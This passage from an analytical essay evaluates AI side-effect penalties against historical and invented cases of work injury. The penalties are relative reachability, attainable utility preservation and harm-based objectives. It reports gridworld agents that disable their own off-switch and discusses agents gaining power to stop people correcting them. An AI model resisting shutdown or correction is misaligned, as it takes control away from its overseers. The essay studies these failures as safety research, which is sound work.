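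Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. To do that, a designer would already have to know which outcomes were bad, and an impact penalty is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, each with one side effect that the agent had an incentive to cause. Their main attainable utility preservation (AUP) agent had a perfect model of the world, planned nine steps ahead and used 30 random auxiliary goals.

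| What the agent should not do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner | failed | passed | passed |
| Bump into a person pacing across its path | failed | passed | passed |
| Disable its off-switch | failed | failed | passed |
| Rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt | passed | failed | passed |
| Stop a pallet that is on its way to a person | passed | passed | passed |

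These results don't establish that measuring effects on auxiliary goals works better than measuring effects on reachable states, because the two agents also differed in other ways. The relative reachability agent used inaction from the start as its baseline and counted only losses. When Turner and colleagues gave AUP that baseline, it failed the vase test, and when they made it count only losses, it disabled the off-switch. They expect relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains. A version of AUP that learned without a model also disabled the off-switch, because it compared only one step at a time and missed most of the delayed effect.

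AUP needed surprisingly few goals. In the crate test, five random goals were enough, although none was specifically about crates. If abilities didn't tend to rise and fall together, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of goals before finding a useful one.

The pacing person represents the requirement that "workers should not be injured". In the gridworld, a collision removes the person from the grid, which changes many of the states the robot can bring about. That is a much cruder event than most work injuries.

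### SafeLife

Both sets of gridworlds were tiny, with a single side effect to avoid in each. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbors they have, and small disturbances can spread far. Their agents, trained without a working side-effect penalty, scored well on their tasks but did a lot of damage.

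In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife. The agent earned rewards for building gray patterns or removing red cells, and its reward did not depend on the green patterns nearby. To measure side effects, they compared the green cells at the end of a round with those that would have been present if the agent had not acted.

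SafeLife has billions of states, too many to define random goals state by state. So the agent first took random actions for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. This goal has no obvious meaning, and nobody chose it with green cells in mind. The agent then learned how well it could pursue the goal, and after that it trained on its real task with the AUP penalty. For most tasks, these two stages took five million steps in total.

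| Task | Reward, compared with the same agent without a penalty | Side effects, compared with the same agent without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | slightly higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

AUP reduced side effects in every task, though by very different amounts. The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests, because in a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Turner and colleagues mostly trained and tested the agents on the same eight levels. Side effects tended to grow when they used more levels, although AUP still did better than no penalty.

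An agent with a cruder penalty, which penalized it for every cell that differed from its starting condition, did less damage than an agent with AUP when removing red cells and when building among many green ones. In those tasks nothing moved unless the agent disturbed it, so the starting state was a good baseline. When new cells kept appearing, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually got no reward.

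Turner and colleagues could not explain some of their findings. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of the gridworld results. They also found that as they raised λ, the agent first became more careful and then stopped moving.

### Tests on language models

These experiments are now six or more years old, and the agents in them were far simpler than the language models that companies use as agents today. In text, nobody can list the possible states or compute how well an agent could pursue each of thirty random goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept AUP's formula but replaced the agent's abilities with ratings from other models, which they call overseers:

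penalty(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the rating that overseer i gives an action, and a₀ is a cautious default action. The program raises λ after a violation and lowers it after a step without one, to keep the average near a target the user sets.

They tested this on text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same actions on criteria such as harm, honesty and fairness. In one game, they ran each setting ten times, with 100 steps per run.

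| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the mildest action | 0% | 35.0 |

With the loosest target, violations fell by about two-fifths with no visible loss of reward. The strictest target reduced the reward by more than a quarter. In a separate coding test, ratings from weaker models kept a stronger agent's misbehavior close to a chosen rate, but the agent solved somewhat fewer problems.

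The game results depend on Claude Sonnet 4.5 already being able to recognize harm. It judged how many violations each action involved, and that judgment determined which action was the default, when λ went up and how the experiment scored the agent. So the method can usefully hold an agent to a limit on harms that another model detects, but AUP was originally meant to avoid harms that nobody had specified. Overman and Bayati add that a method that controls an average rate is poorly suited to preventing rare catastrophes.

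### Keeping future tasks possible

The ratings in the penalty can be about anything, so they don't have to be about the agent's abilities. Other researchers have included people in the formula more directly, starting with what people might want next.

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that side effects matter because people may want the robot to do something else afterward. If it breaks the vase, it can't put flowers in it later. They therefore give the agent an extra reward for the tasks that it could still do:

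extra reward(s) = β × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that people ask for task i next, and Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ if the agent could complete that task in n steps. The number β sets how much future tasks count. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, since the task might end at any moment.

On its own, this reward leads to interference. Suppose a robot can either let a person eat a meal or hold on to it. Once the person has eaten, no future task can involve the food. If a task with the uneaten food and a task with the empty plate are equally likely, γ is 0.9 and β is 1, the robot gets 0.45 in extra reward after the first moment for leaving the person alone and 0.855 for holding on to the meal. It keeps the food so that it can still do either task.

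To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the imaginary one could also have done it. The person would have eaten the meal if the robot had done nothing, so keeping it no longer earns credit for the task with the food. Keeping it now brings only 0.405, and the robot does better by leaving the person alone. In a world without chance events, this version gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability measured against a baseline of inaction from the start. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in such worlds the agent never has a reason to interfere.

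In the tests, an agent that computed this reward exactly avoided every side effect and left the sushi alone. When the task itself needed an irreversible step, an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state did no better than one with no extra reward. But the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An agent using a neural network approximation handled that puzzle and caused about one side effect per round, compared with three for the agent without the extra reward.

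This approach treats people only as a source of future requests. The formula still measures what the robot can do for them and leaves out their ability to do things for themselves.

### Counting other people's welfare

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, changed whose prospects the agent considers. When their agent finishes its task in state s, it receives

α₁ × its own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s)

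V(s) is how well someone else can expect to do from state s onward, and P(V) is the probability that V correctly describes that person. The agent therefore doesn't need to know exactly who is there or what they want. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to other people's. If α₂ is zero, the agent is indifferent to other people, like the optimizers in the earlier examples.

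In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop with a single key. Every step cost a point, and an agent that never got the key lost far more. The first agent learned with α₁ set to 1, and the second followed fixed rules.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
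| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. In this case, a tiny amount of consideration prevents nearly all of the harm. An agent that goes last loses eight points and saves the other agent eight, so it would choose to go last only if it valued the other agent above itself.

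Too much consideration for one person can hurt someone else. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner hates trespassers. An agent that gives the owner a weight of 1 walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, the agent gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the long way.

Adding up everyone's welfare also allows one person's gain to cancel another's loss. Suppose an action leaves Ann 5 points worse off and Ben 6 points better off than if the agent had done nothing. The sum rises by 1, so the agent has a reason to go ahead. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a version that gives no credit for improvements over the starting state, so Ann's 5-point loss counts in full and Ben's gain counts for nothing. In another version, the agent considers only whoever ends up worst off.

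AUP could serve several stakeholders in a similar way if a designer replaced the robot's auxiliary goals with those of the people affected and measured what each person could still achieve. Because AUP adds up the absolute value of each difference, Ben's gain could not cancel Ann's loss. But it would penalize the agent 11 points, because it would count Ben's gain as impact too. A measure that counts only losses seems better for protecting people, even though the off-switch was a good reason to count gains in the agent's own abilities.

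All of these versions need information that the original penalties were designed to do without. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent already has reasonable guesses about what other people value, and they don't say how it would get them. They also acknowledge the old problem of comparing one person's points with another's. If an agent is penalized for its effect on others when it finishes, it may have a reason never to finish.

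### Comparing a person with what would have happened to them

Welfare totals can also hide harm when chance is involved. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so an agent that considers only survival has no preference between them.

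Most doctors would choose the first, because it kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. Of every 100 patients given the second, 20 die, and 10 of those would have recovered without treatment. The second makes up for these deaths by saving more of the patients who would have died untreated.

| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
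| First treatment | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Second treatment | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Richens and colleagues define harm as how much better off a person would have been under a default action, averaged over what might have happened to that person:

h = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U is the person's own utility. The agent then maximizes U − λh, where λh has the same form as an impact penalty. The default action sets the baseline, and the deviation measure counts only losses, in this case to a person instead of to the agent's abilities. If survival is worth 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent chooses the first for any positive λ.

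They applied the idea to a statistical model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from clinical trials. In the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%. They did not test these doses on patients, and they counted as harm only symptoms that got worse than they would have been without the drug.

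Penalizing risk has a different effect from penalizing harm. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages Alice's investment and is penalized for variable returns. It would shrink or cancel her investment rather than make a trade that is certain to add $10, because the trade would not reduce the variation. An assistant that is penalized for harm never lowers her expected return, and it distinguishes losses it caused from losses the market would have caused anyway.

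They also proved a more general result about objectives that depend only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, and not on what would otherwise have happened. For any such objective, under mild conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would cause an agent that maximizes it to do needless harm, even if the agent retrains after the change. A designer can teach the agent that the second treatment is bad, but that lesson may be wrong once the treatments work differently.

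Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so survival figures alone can't show whether the treatment kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. The agent therefore needs a model of what causes what. Without a full model, it can sometimes calculate an upper limit on the harm.

Someone also has to choose the default action. A new drug is naturally compared with a placebo, and a careless doctor with standard care. In the invented warehouse, a rate of 400 items an hour does a good deal of harm if the default is 200, but none if the default is the 400 that the manager already requires.

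## Would an impact penalty have registered these injuries?

An impact penalty can change a manager's choice of pace only if it is larger for a fast pace than for a slow one. To check this, we can treat whoever sets the pace as the agent. That could be Taylor at Bethlehem, an employer who offers a piece rate, or the managers and software behind a warehouse quota.

The vase in the robot's path was an easy case for an impact penalty. The robot's model of the world included the vase, which was intact until the robot acted. Nobody was going to replace it, the damage was immediate, and the vase did not react to the robot's plans. A picker's shoulder can differ from the vase in all of these ways, and any one of them may cause a penalty to miss the injury.

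### Are workers' bodies in the model?

In the invented warehouse, every 100 workers suffer 5 injuries a year at a rate of 200 items an hour, 7 at 300 and 13 at 400. Suppose the manager's program models the rate, the orders and the number of pickers at their stations, but not injuries. In that model, two situations that differ only in the condition of someone's back are the same state, so injuries can't add to the penalty.

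The rate itself changes between 200 and 400, but the manager can change it back any morning. Relative reachability counts how many states have become harder to reach. If only permanent losses count, it is zero here, so the manager picks 400 however large the penalty weight is.

There are good reasons to build models like this. Lindner and colleagues discuss the advice that an agent should not represent the world in too much detail. A program that forecasts online sales, for example, can work with totals instead of modeling every customer. An agent that followed this advice in a warehouse would track a headcount instead of each picker, so its model would leave out the workers' bodies, where the injuries occur.

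The model may still include injuries through their effect on output. If it tracked each picker's speed, it would include the Pennsylvania worker's slowdown after he hurt his shoulder, but only while he stayed in the job. It would leave out the injury of a colleague who kept up the pace in pain.

A penalty on counterfactual harm has the same weakness. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calculates such harm with the AI's own internal model. If that model leaves out injuries, the program finds no difference in harm between 200 and 400. The paper also proves that an AI's behavior narrows down what it could believe about the harm it causes, so an outsider can estimate those beliefs. An auditor might learn this way that a quota program expects no harm from a fast pace, but would need injury records to check whether it is right.

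### What counts as doing nothing?

Now suppose that the program has the full injury figures, and that the penalty depends on how far yearly injuries differ from a baseline.

| What "doing nothing" means | Injuries in the baseline | Deviation at 200 items an hour | At 300 | At 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the warehouse | 0 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Working at the slowest rate, 200 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
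| Keeping an existing rate of 400, counting only extra injuries | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping an existing rate of 400, counting changes in both directions | 13 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

If the warehouse already runs at 400, keeping that rate incurs no penalty. A measure that counts changes in both directions is worse still, because it penalizes the manager for slowing down. Cutting the rate to 300 would prevent six injuries, but the measure counts preventing them as impact, so a larger penalty weight gives the manager more reason to stay at 400.

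A further problem with a baseline that updates at every step is that it penalizes a lasting change only once. If the manager raises the rate from 200 to 400 in January, the penalty applies then, but by February doing nothing means leaving the rate at 400, so there is no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues wanted each change to bring one penalty, at the moment it brings its reward. That suits a robot that earns a single reward for lifting a vase off a belt, but the manager gets a higher score for faster picking every month.

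Sometimes the pace rises without any action. In the invented delivery example, the deadline shrank because the program kept learning from its riders. If "doing nothing" means letting the program retrain as usual, the baseline deadline shortens too, and the penalty stays at zero.

Taylor's case is easier because his changes can be compared with the 12½ tons a man that a gang was already loading when he arrived. An employer who introduces piece rates can likewise compare them with the hourly pay they replace. Amazon's quotas had been in place for years before anyone outside examined them, so by then they were part of the existing state. A warehouse running at 400 is arranged to suit the firm, not necessarily its workers, which weakens the usual argument for protecting the existing state, that people have arranged the world to suit themselves.

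Richens and colleagues let the user choose the default action, and they show why no single default fits every case. Alice doesn't harm Bob by not giving him golf clubs, because she never owed him any. A shop clerk who withholds clubs that Bob has already paid for does harm him. The action and result are the same, but the default differs because the clerk had an obligation. By this reasoning, if law or contract entitles pickers to a safe pace, that pace is the default, and a rate of 400 does harm however long it has been in force. But anyone who thinks 400 is acceptable will choose a different default, and the formula can't determine which default is right.

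A rival definition, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In simple cases, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and another available action would have left them better off. If the level is "uninjured" and the available rates run from 200 to 400, keeping the old rate of 400 harms the eight workers in every 100 who would have been safe at 200, just as newly setting that rate would. The other five injured workers would be hurt at any available rate, so choosing 400 doesn't harm them.

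Richens and colleagues object that this definition can blame people who did no harm. In their example, an officer doesn't try to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier anyway. The definition still counts the officer's decision as harmful, because it allows a comparison with a rescue in which the second sharpshooter doesn't shoot. The warehouse example doesn't raise this problem, but someone still has to decide what level of well-being workers are due.

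### Whose abilities does the penalty measure?

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both measure what the agent itself can do. If the agent is a firm, its abilities depend on having enough pickers, and it can hire new ones.

Suppose 100 pickers each work 250 days a year, or 25,000 days of picking in total. At 400 items an hour, eight more of them get hurt than at 200. If the firm replaces each injured worker in two days, it loses 16 days of picking, or 0.06% of the total. If it needs six months to find and train each replacement, it loses about 1,000 days, or 4%. The firm's loss is about 60 times as large in the second case, though the workers' injuries are the same.

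The size of an AUP penalty would therefore depend mostly on how hard the workers are to replace. It might have protected an experienced molder at Watertown fairly well, but it would have done little for the laborers at Bethlehem, where Taylor had no trouble finding suitable men, or for Amazon's pickers, who leave so quickly that the company is always hiring anyway.

Krakovna and colleagues noticed a similar problem with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. A robot that destroys one object on a conveyor belt and puts another in its place may have as much control as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not register the destruction. Relative reachability compares states one by one and can register the swap. In a warehouse, it could distinguish an injured Ann from her healthy replacement, as long as the model still tracks Ann as an individual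 after she leaves.

Even then, the penalty would be small. Suppose the model records whether each of the 100 pickers is healthy or permanently injured, and all the injuries in the example are permanent. Each injury then halves the number of reachable states. After the five injuries that happen at any pace, 1/32 of the states are still reachable, and after 13 only 1/8,192 are. The eight extra injuries therefore add a penalty of about 0.03, while a single injury in a workforce where nobody else had been hurt would add 0.5. As with the hundred vases, the penalty for hurting someone is smaller when more workers would be injured anyway.

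Many work injuries heal. A version of relative reachability that counts only permanent losses gives no penalty for a sprained wrist, however long it hurts. A version that also counts delays would penalize the sprain in proportion to how long recovery takes.

Turner, who devised AUP, has pointed out the gap between what an agent could do for people and what people can get it to do. In a comment on Barnett's survey *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), he wrote that someone who steals your television could easily give it back, but that doesn't mean you can get them to. Similarly, a manager who sets a rate of 400 can still let an exhausted picker rest, but the picker can't make the manager do so.

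Considerate objectives, which give the agent a share of other people's expected welfare, pass this test by design. Their basic version also needs no baseline. It compares how well people would do at 200 and at 400, so an existing rate of 400 gets no special treatment. (The version that gives no credit for improving on the starting state loses this advantage.)

The basic version assumes that the agent finishes its work before anyone else acts. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say this roughly fits a household robot that works while the family is out. A warehouse quota, however, stays in force all day while the pickers work. For such cases, they offer a version in which the agent gets a share of other people's rewards at every step.

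Someone then has to find out what the pickers' rewards are. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest watching people, running simulations or asking large numbers of them, and warn that a wrong answer could make a policy look kind when it isn't. Watching would be especially misleading here, because a program that recorded pickers hurrying all day, with no data on the threat of losing their jobs, might infer that they like to hurry.

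Another way is for the agent to put itself in the other person's place and estimate what they value by projecting some of its own rewards onto them. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) proposes this as a complement to general impact penalties. It works for agents with similar goals. A quota program is rewarded for items picked, so it would estimate that the picker also values picking more.

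### When a net gain hides an injury

Considerate objectives and counterfactual harm can give different results even when both use accurate information about workers. For example, the picker on piece rates earns an extra $2,000 a year at 300 items an hour and $4,000 at 400, and an injury costs her $50,000.

Of every 100 workers, two who would have been safe at 200 get hurt at 300. Each of them loses $50,000 and gains $2,000 in pay, for a net loss of $48,000. The other 98 each gain $2,000.

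| Rate | Average benefit per worker | Average harm per worker | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $1,960 | $960 | $1,000 |
| 400 | $3,680 | $3,680 | $0 |

An employer with a considerate objective would find that workers gain $1,000 on average at 300 and would have no reason to discourage it. The version that counts only losses would give no reason to discourage it either, because it compares expected welfare before anyone knows who will get hurt. Counterfactual harm keeps the $960 separate, so the employer can give it extra weight.

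Which of these is right depends on whether a worker may accept a risk for money. People who think informed consent is enough to justify the risk will prefer the considerate objective, while those who think an employer has a special duty not to injure people will want the harm counted separately.

### Does the penalty look far enough ahead?

A penalty that sums expected harm over every hour still counts injuries when the risk in each hour is small. In the invented warehouse, 100 pickers work 200,000 hours a year, so the eight extra injuries at 400 amount to one for every 25,000 hours of work. Adding up the expected harm of all those hours still gives eight injuries.

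Delay is a bigger difficulty. Turner and colleagues compared outcomes after nine steps and used a discount factor of 0.996, so something n steps away counts for 0.996ⁿ of its full value. In a warehouse, the effect of these settings would depend on how long a step lasts.

| Length of one step | Nine steps take | Weight falls by half after | Weight of an injury five years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pick, at 400 an hour | 81 seconds | 26 minutes | practically zero |
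| One shift | about two weeks | about eight months | 0.7% |
| One week | nine weeks | just over three years | 35% |

These settings come from gridworld rounds of at most 20 steps, and nobody proposed them for a warehouse. Still, the table shows that if a designer chose a natural step for the task, such as one item, the penalty would miss almost every injury that takes longer than a shift to develop.

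A longer horizon helps less than it might seem to. At the end of its nine steps, the AUP agent compares how well it could pursue each goal from that point on. If one of those goals is a healthy workforce, the penalty becomes large only when a strained shoulder would no longer recover with rest. Until then, the agent could rest the worker and pursue that goal almost as well as before.

A model that recorded strain as it built up would avoid much of this delay. Amazon's Project Elderwand estimated the load on a picker's spine over a single shift, and a penalty on that figure would apply years before the picker developed a back injury. Taylor's nearest equivalent was workers' tiredness at the end of the day, which was a much poorer guide.

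Long predictions are also unreliable. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that people care a lot about delayed effects, such as diabetes after years of sugary food, but that errors build up in a simulation the further ahead it runs. They conclude that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method can't properly calculate these effects outside simple worlds. They ran no experiments, but their argument fits the injury research well, since even the studies of farmworkers' kidneys followed people for only a shift at a time.

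### Does it predict how workers respond?

A quota injures workers largely through how they respond to it, such as by skipping safety steps. A model that leaves out these responses won't predict the injuries they cause.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that everyone except the learning agent follows a fixed policy. A fixed policy can include a response such as "hurry when the target goes up", but only if someone has built it in. Suppose the modeled pickers always lift with the same care and miss the target when it is too high. Modeled injuries would then stay at 5 per 100 at every rate, and the penalty for choosing 400 would be zero.

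AUP also introduces an error when it simulates the future, because it assumes the agent does nothing for the remaining steps after the action being evaluated. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump as if the jumper couldn't prepare to land. A simulated manager who sets a quota and then does nothing never gives anyone a written warning, so the simulated pickers could safely ignore the quota, even though real pickers would expect warnings.

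The agent could learn from experience how people respond, but Schimpf and Fluri point out that these methods need a warm-up period before they can prevent anything. Turner and colleagues' gridworld agent explored at random for 4,000 rounds. In a warehouse, the agent would be trying random quotas on people, and some would get hurt while it learned which quotas were dangerous. Training in a simulation would avoid those injuries, but the simulation would again need to include the right human responses.

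A manager might argue that if they refused to set a rate of 400, head office would soon give the job to someone who would set it. If that is true, the same number of workers would get hurt whether or not the manager refused, and a simple comparison of the two cases would show no harm.

Richens and colleagues discuss a version of this argument involving thieves. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, so Bob ends up no worse off than if Alice had left them alone. To capture the sense in which Alice still harmed him, they calculate harm with Eve's behavior held fixed. In the warehouse, if head office's response is held fixed, the calculation again includes the eight extra injuries.

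But the same technique can make piece rates look harmless. If the analysis holds the worker's pace fixed, the piece rate changes only the pay, and no extra injuries appear. So the analyst has to hold one person's response fixed and let another's vary, and Richens and colleagues leave that choice to the analyst. Employers and critics of piecework would probably choose differently.

### How the methods do on each case

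The table applies each method's published form to the three cases. For relative reachability and AUP, the baseline is doing nothing at the latest step. Nobody seems to have tried any of these methods on a model of a real workplace, so the verdicts follow from the formulas and what is known about each case.

| | Relative reachability | AUP | Considerate objectives | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
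| Taylor's task | Barely. The old pace is a usable baseline, but injuries that heal count for little and permanent ones for less and less. | Barely. The company could replace a laborer at little cost. | Yes, if the model covers what the work does to laborers, including those who give up and leave. | Yes, with the old pace as the default, if someone can estimate who would otherwise have stayed well. |
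| Piece rates | Barely. The employer can undo the pay change, and the model must predict how workers change their pace. | Barely. Injuries hardly affect what the employer can produce if new workers are easy to find. | Only if the extra pay fails to cover workers' expected losses. | Yes, with hourly pay as the default, if the analysis includes workers' choice of pace. |
| Warehouse quotas | No. The existing quota is the baseline, so keeping it costs nothing. | No. The baseline is the same, and slowing down may itself count as impact. | Yes, if the model covers workers' health and how they respond to the quota. | Only if the default is slower than the existing pace. |

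The "yes" entries depend on information that was often missing. No doctor followed the men who gave up at Bethlehem. Amazon had far better records, but Core AI's data left out the expected rates. An agent trained on that data could have learned how speed and injury are correlated without learning how raising the target would affect injuries.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of impact penalties can answer that these injuries are the wrong test of the method. In the same comment on Barnett's survey, Turner described AUP as a way to build an agent that achieves its goal "without acting to gain or lose power". He wanted to prevent two kinds of catastrophe. In one, the agent changes the world so much that people can no longer get what they want even after they correct its goal. In the other, it gains enough power to stop them from correcting it. A harmful quota is neither kind of catastrophe,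 because the firm can lower it at any time.

This is a good answer for AUP as Turner came to see it, because a method isn't defective for missing harms it wasn't meant to detect. Krakovna and colleagues likewise did not present relative reachability as a complete solution to side effects.

But Turner and colleagues originally made a broader case for AUP. They introduced it with the example of a robotic factory assistant that should avoid mistakes such as breaking expensive equipment or "harming workers". AUP passed their gridworld test for harming workers, but that test involved a collision, which is much more like a broken vase than a worn shoulder. A quota can also be reversible for the firm but not for the worker, because withdrawing it doesn't heal a permanent injury.

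### Does the repair need hindsight?

Supporters can also say that a designer could repair these failures by putting injuries in the model, choosing a slower baseline, measuring workers' abilities instead of the firm's, looking further ahead and simulating how people respond to targets. The objection is that these repairs require hindsight, and the method was attractive because designers didn't have to think of each harm, such as a broken vase, in advance. Anyone who knew enough to make the repairs would already know that a fast pace hurts people, and could subtract points for injuries and skip the impact penalty.

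The objection is partly right, but it conflates listing a harm in the objective with including it in the model. Suppose a designer has never thought about farmworkers' kidneys but uses a model that includes a lot of general physiology, and the penalty covers each worker's ability to pursue a range of goals. If the model predicts that working through breaks in the heat will damage workers' kidneys, it will also predict that they can do less afterward, and the penalty will rise. The designer did not have to list the harm, although someone had to discover it.

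The gridworld results give some reason to think this could work, since a few random goals were enough to protect the crate. A bad shoulder interferes with sleeping, driving and lifting a child, so a few goals chosen at random for a worker might well include one that it affects. Du and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea with an assistant that tried to increase a person's empowerment. According to Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, it sometimes did better than methods that tried to infer the person's goal. Nobody has shown that the idea works for injuries.

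Some repairs require a designer to know more in advance than others. A designer could extend the horizon to the length of a working life without knowing anything about shoulders. Predicting the work's effects over that period does require such knowledge, and the data come from people who have already been hurt. Setting the baseline depends on whether a picker is entitled to a pace of 200 or 300, which medical evidence can't settle even in hindsight.

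The objection therefore applies differently to each historical case. In 1899 nobody had good evidence about what years of loading iron did to a man's back, so a penalty calculated from what Taylor knew would not have registered the damage either. Amazon, by contrast, kept an injury log and warned about repeated movement in its own ergonomics policy. Head office could have included injuries in managers' scores without any theory of impact. An impact penalty is most useful between these extremes, when the information exists somewhere but whoever wrote the objective overlooked it.

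Language models may expand that middle ground, since they are trained on a great deal of text about lifting, fatigue and repetitive work. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation. One system, ToolEmu, uses a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so that risky actions can be found without real consequences. A firm could test a quota similarly, with a model simulating the pickers. This would be much safer than experimenting on people, but it could reveal only the injuries that the model already associates with fast work.

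Each repair also removes some of the neutrality that made impact penalties appealing. Rohin Shah, whom Barnett quotes, doubted that a measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the agent do something useful. In a warehouse, a neutral measure sensitive enough to register a sore wrist would presumably also register new shelves and faster trucks, so the firm could hardly change anything. Giving sore wrists more weight than new shelves solves this problem, but someone has to make that value judgment.

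Asking people may require the least foresight. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a high penalty as a sign that it should consult its designer before going ahead. But if the baseline is an existing quota, the penalty would be zero and the agent would never ask. Even if it did, the designer might not know the answer. The molders at Watertown needed no stopwatch or injury log to point out dangerous steps that the standard times left out. An agent that regularly asked workers could learn that something hurt without having to model how the work affects their bodies, though it would need a reason to act on what they told it.

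## Would a penalty have made the optimizer slow down?

Even a penalty that counts every injury will slow the work only if it outweighs the output the manager gains by working people faster. In the invented warehouse, the manager who lost ten points per injury still chose 400 items an hour. How much such a manager slows the pace depends on the penalty weight, λ.

### How large λ has to be

Suppose head office scores the manager on

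r − λ × (injuries above 5)

where r is the hourly rate and injuries are per 100 workers a year. The score leaves out the five injuries that happen at any pace, because no choice of rate prevents them. The extra injuries follow the same curve as before, 2((r − 200)/100)². If x is the number of hundreds of items above 200, then

score = 200 + 100x − 2λx²

A little more speed gains 100 points per unit of x and costs 4λx. The manager speeds up until the two are equal, at x = 25/λ, which gives

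best rate = 200 + 2,500/λ

If the formula gives more than 400, the manager picks 400, the top of the range.

| Penalty weight | Score at 250 items an hour | At 300 | At 400 | Best rate | Injuries at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 12.5 | 243.75 | 275 | 300 | 400 | 13 |
| λ = 25 | 237.5 | 250 | 200 | 300 | 7 |
| λ = 50 | 225 | 200 | 0 | 250 | 5.5 |
| λ = 25, but only half of injuries recorded | 243.75 | 275 | 300 | 400 | 13 |

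In the last row, each extra injury has an even chance of being logged, so it lowers the score by an average of 12.5 points instead of 25. The scores are the same as in the first row, and the manager goes back to 400.

Any weight λ up to 12.5 leaves the rate at 400. Someone who raised λ from 2 to 10 and saw no change might wrongly conclude that managers ignore penalties. Above 12.5, doubling λ cuts the extra injuries to a quarter.

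We can convert λ into money to compare it with real prices. If 100 workers each pick one more item an hour for 2,000 hours a year, they pick 200,000 more items. At an invented profit of one cent an item, that is worth $2,000, so a λ of 25 amounts to $50,000 per injury. The picker on piece rates also stood to lose $50,000 and earned one cent an item, and she chose 300 too.

If the firm earned five cents an item, the penalty would have to be $250,000 per injury to bring the rate down to 300. A fixed penalty therefore reduces the rate less as output becomes more valuable. And if employers bear only a fifth of the cost of an injury, as the British figures suggest, a $50,000 injury costs the firm $10,000, which corresponds to a weight of 5, and the manager picks a rate of 400.

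### Insurance premiums that rise with claims

The main price that American employers pay for injuries is workers' compensation, insurance that covers medical care and part of lost wages whoever was at fault. It costs them roughly $100 billion a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance. Insurers usually base a larger firm's premium partly on its own past claims, which is called experience rating. In simplified form,

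premium = standard premium × (Z × actual claims / expected claims + 1 − Z)

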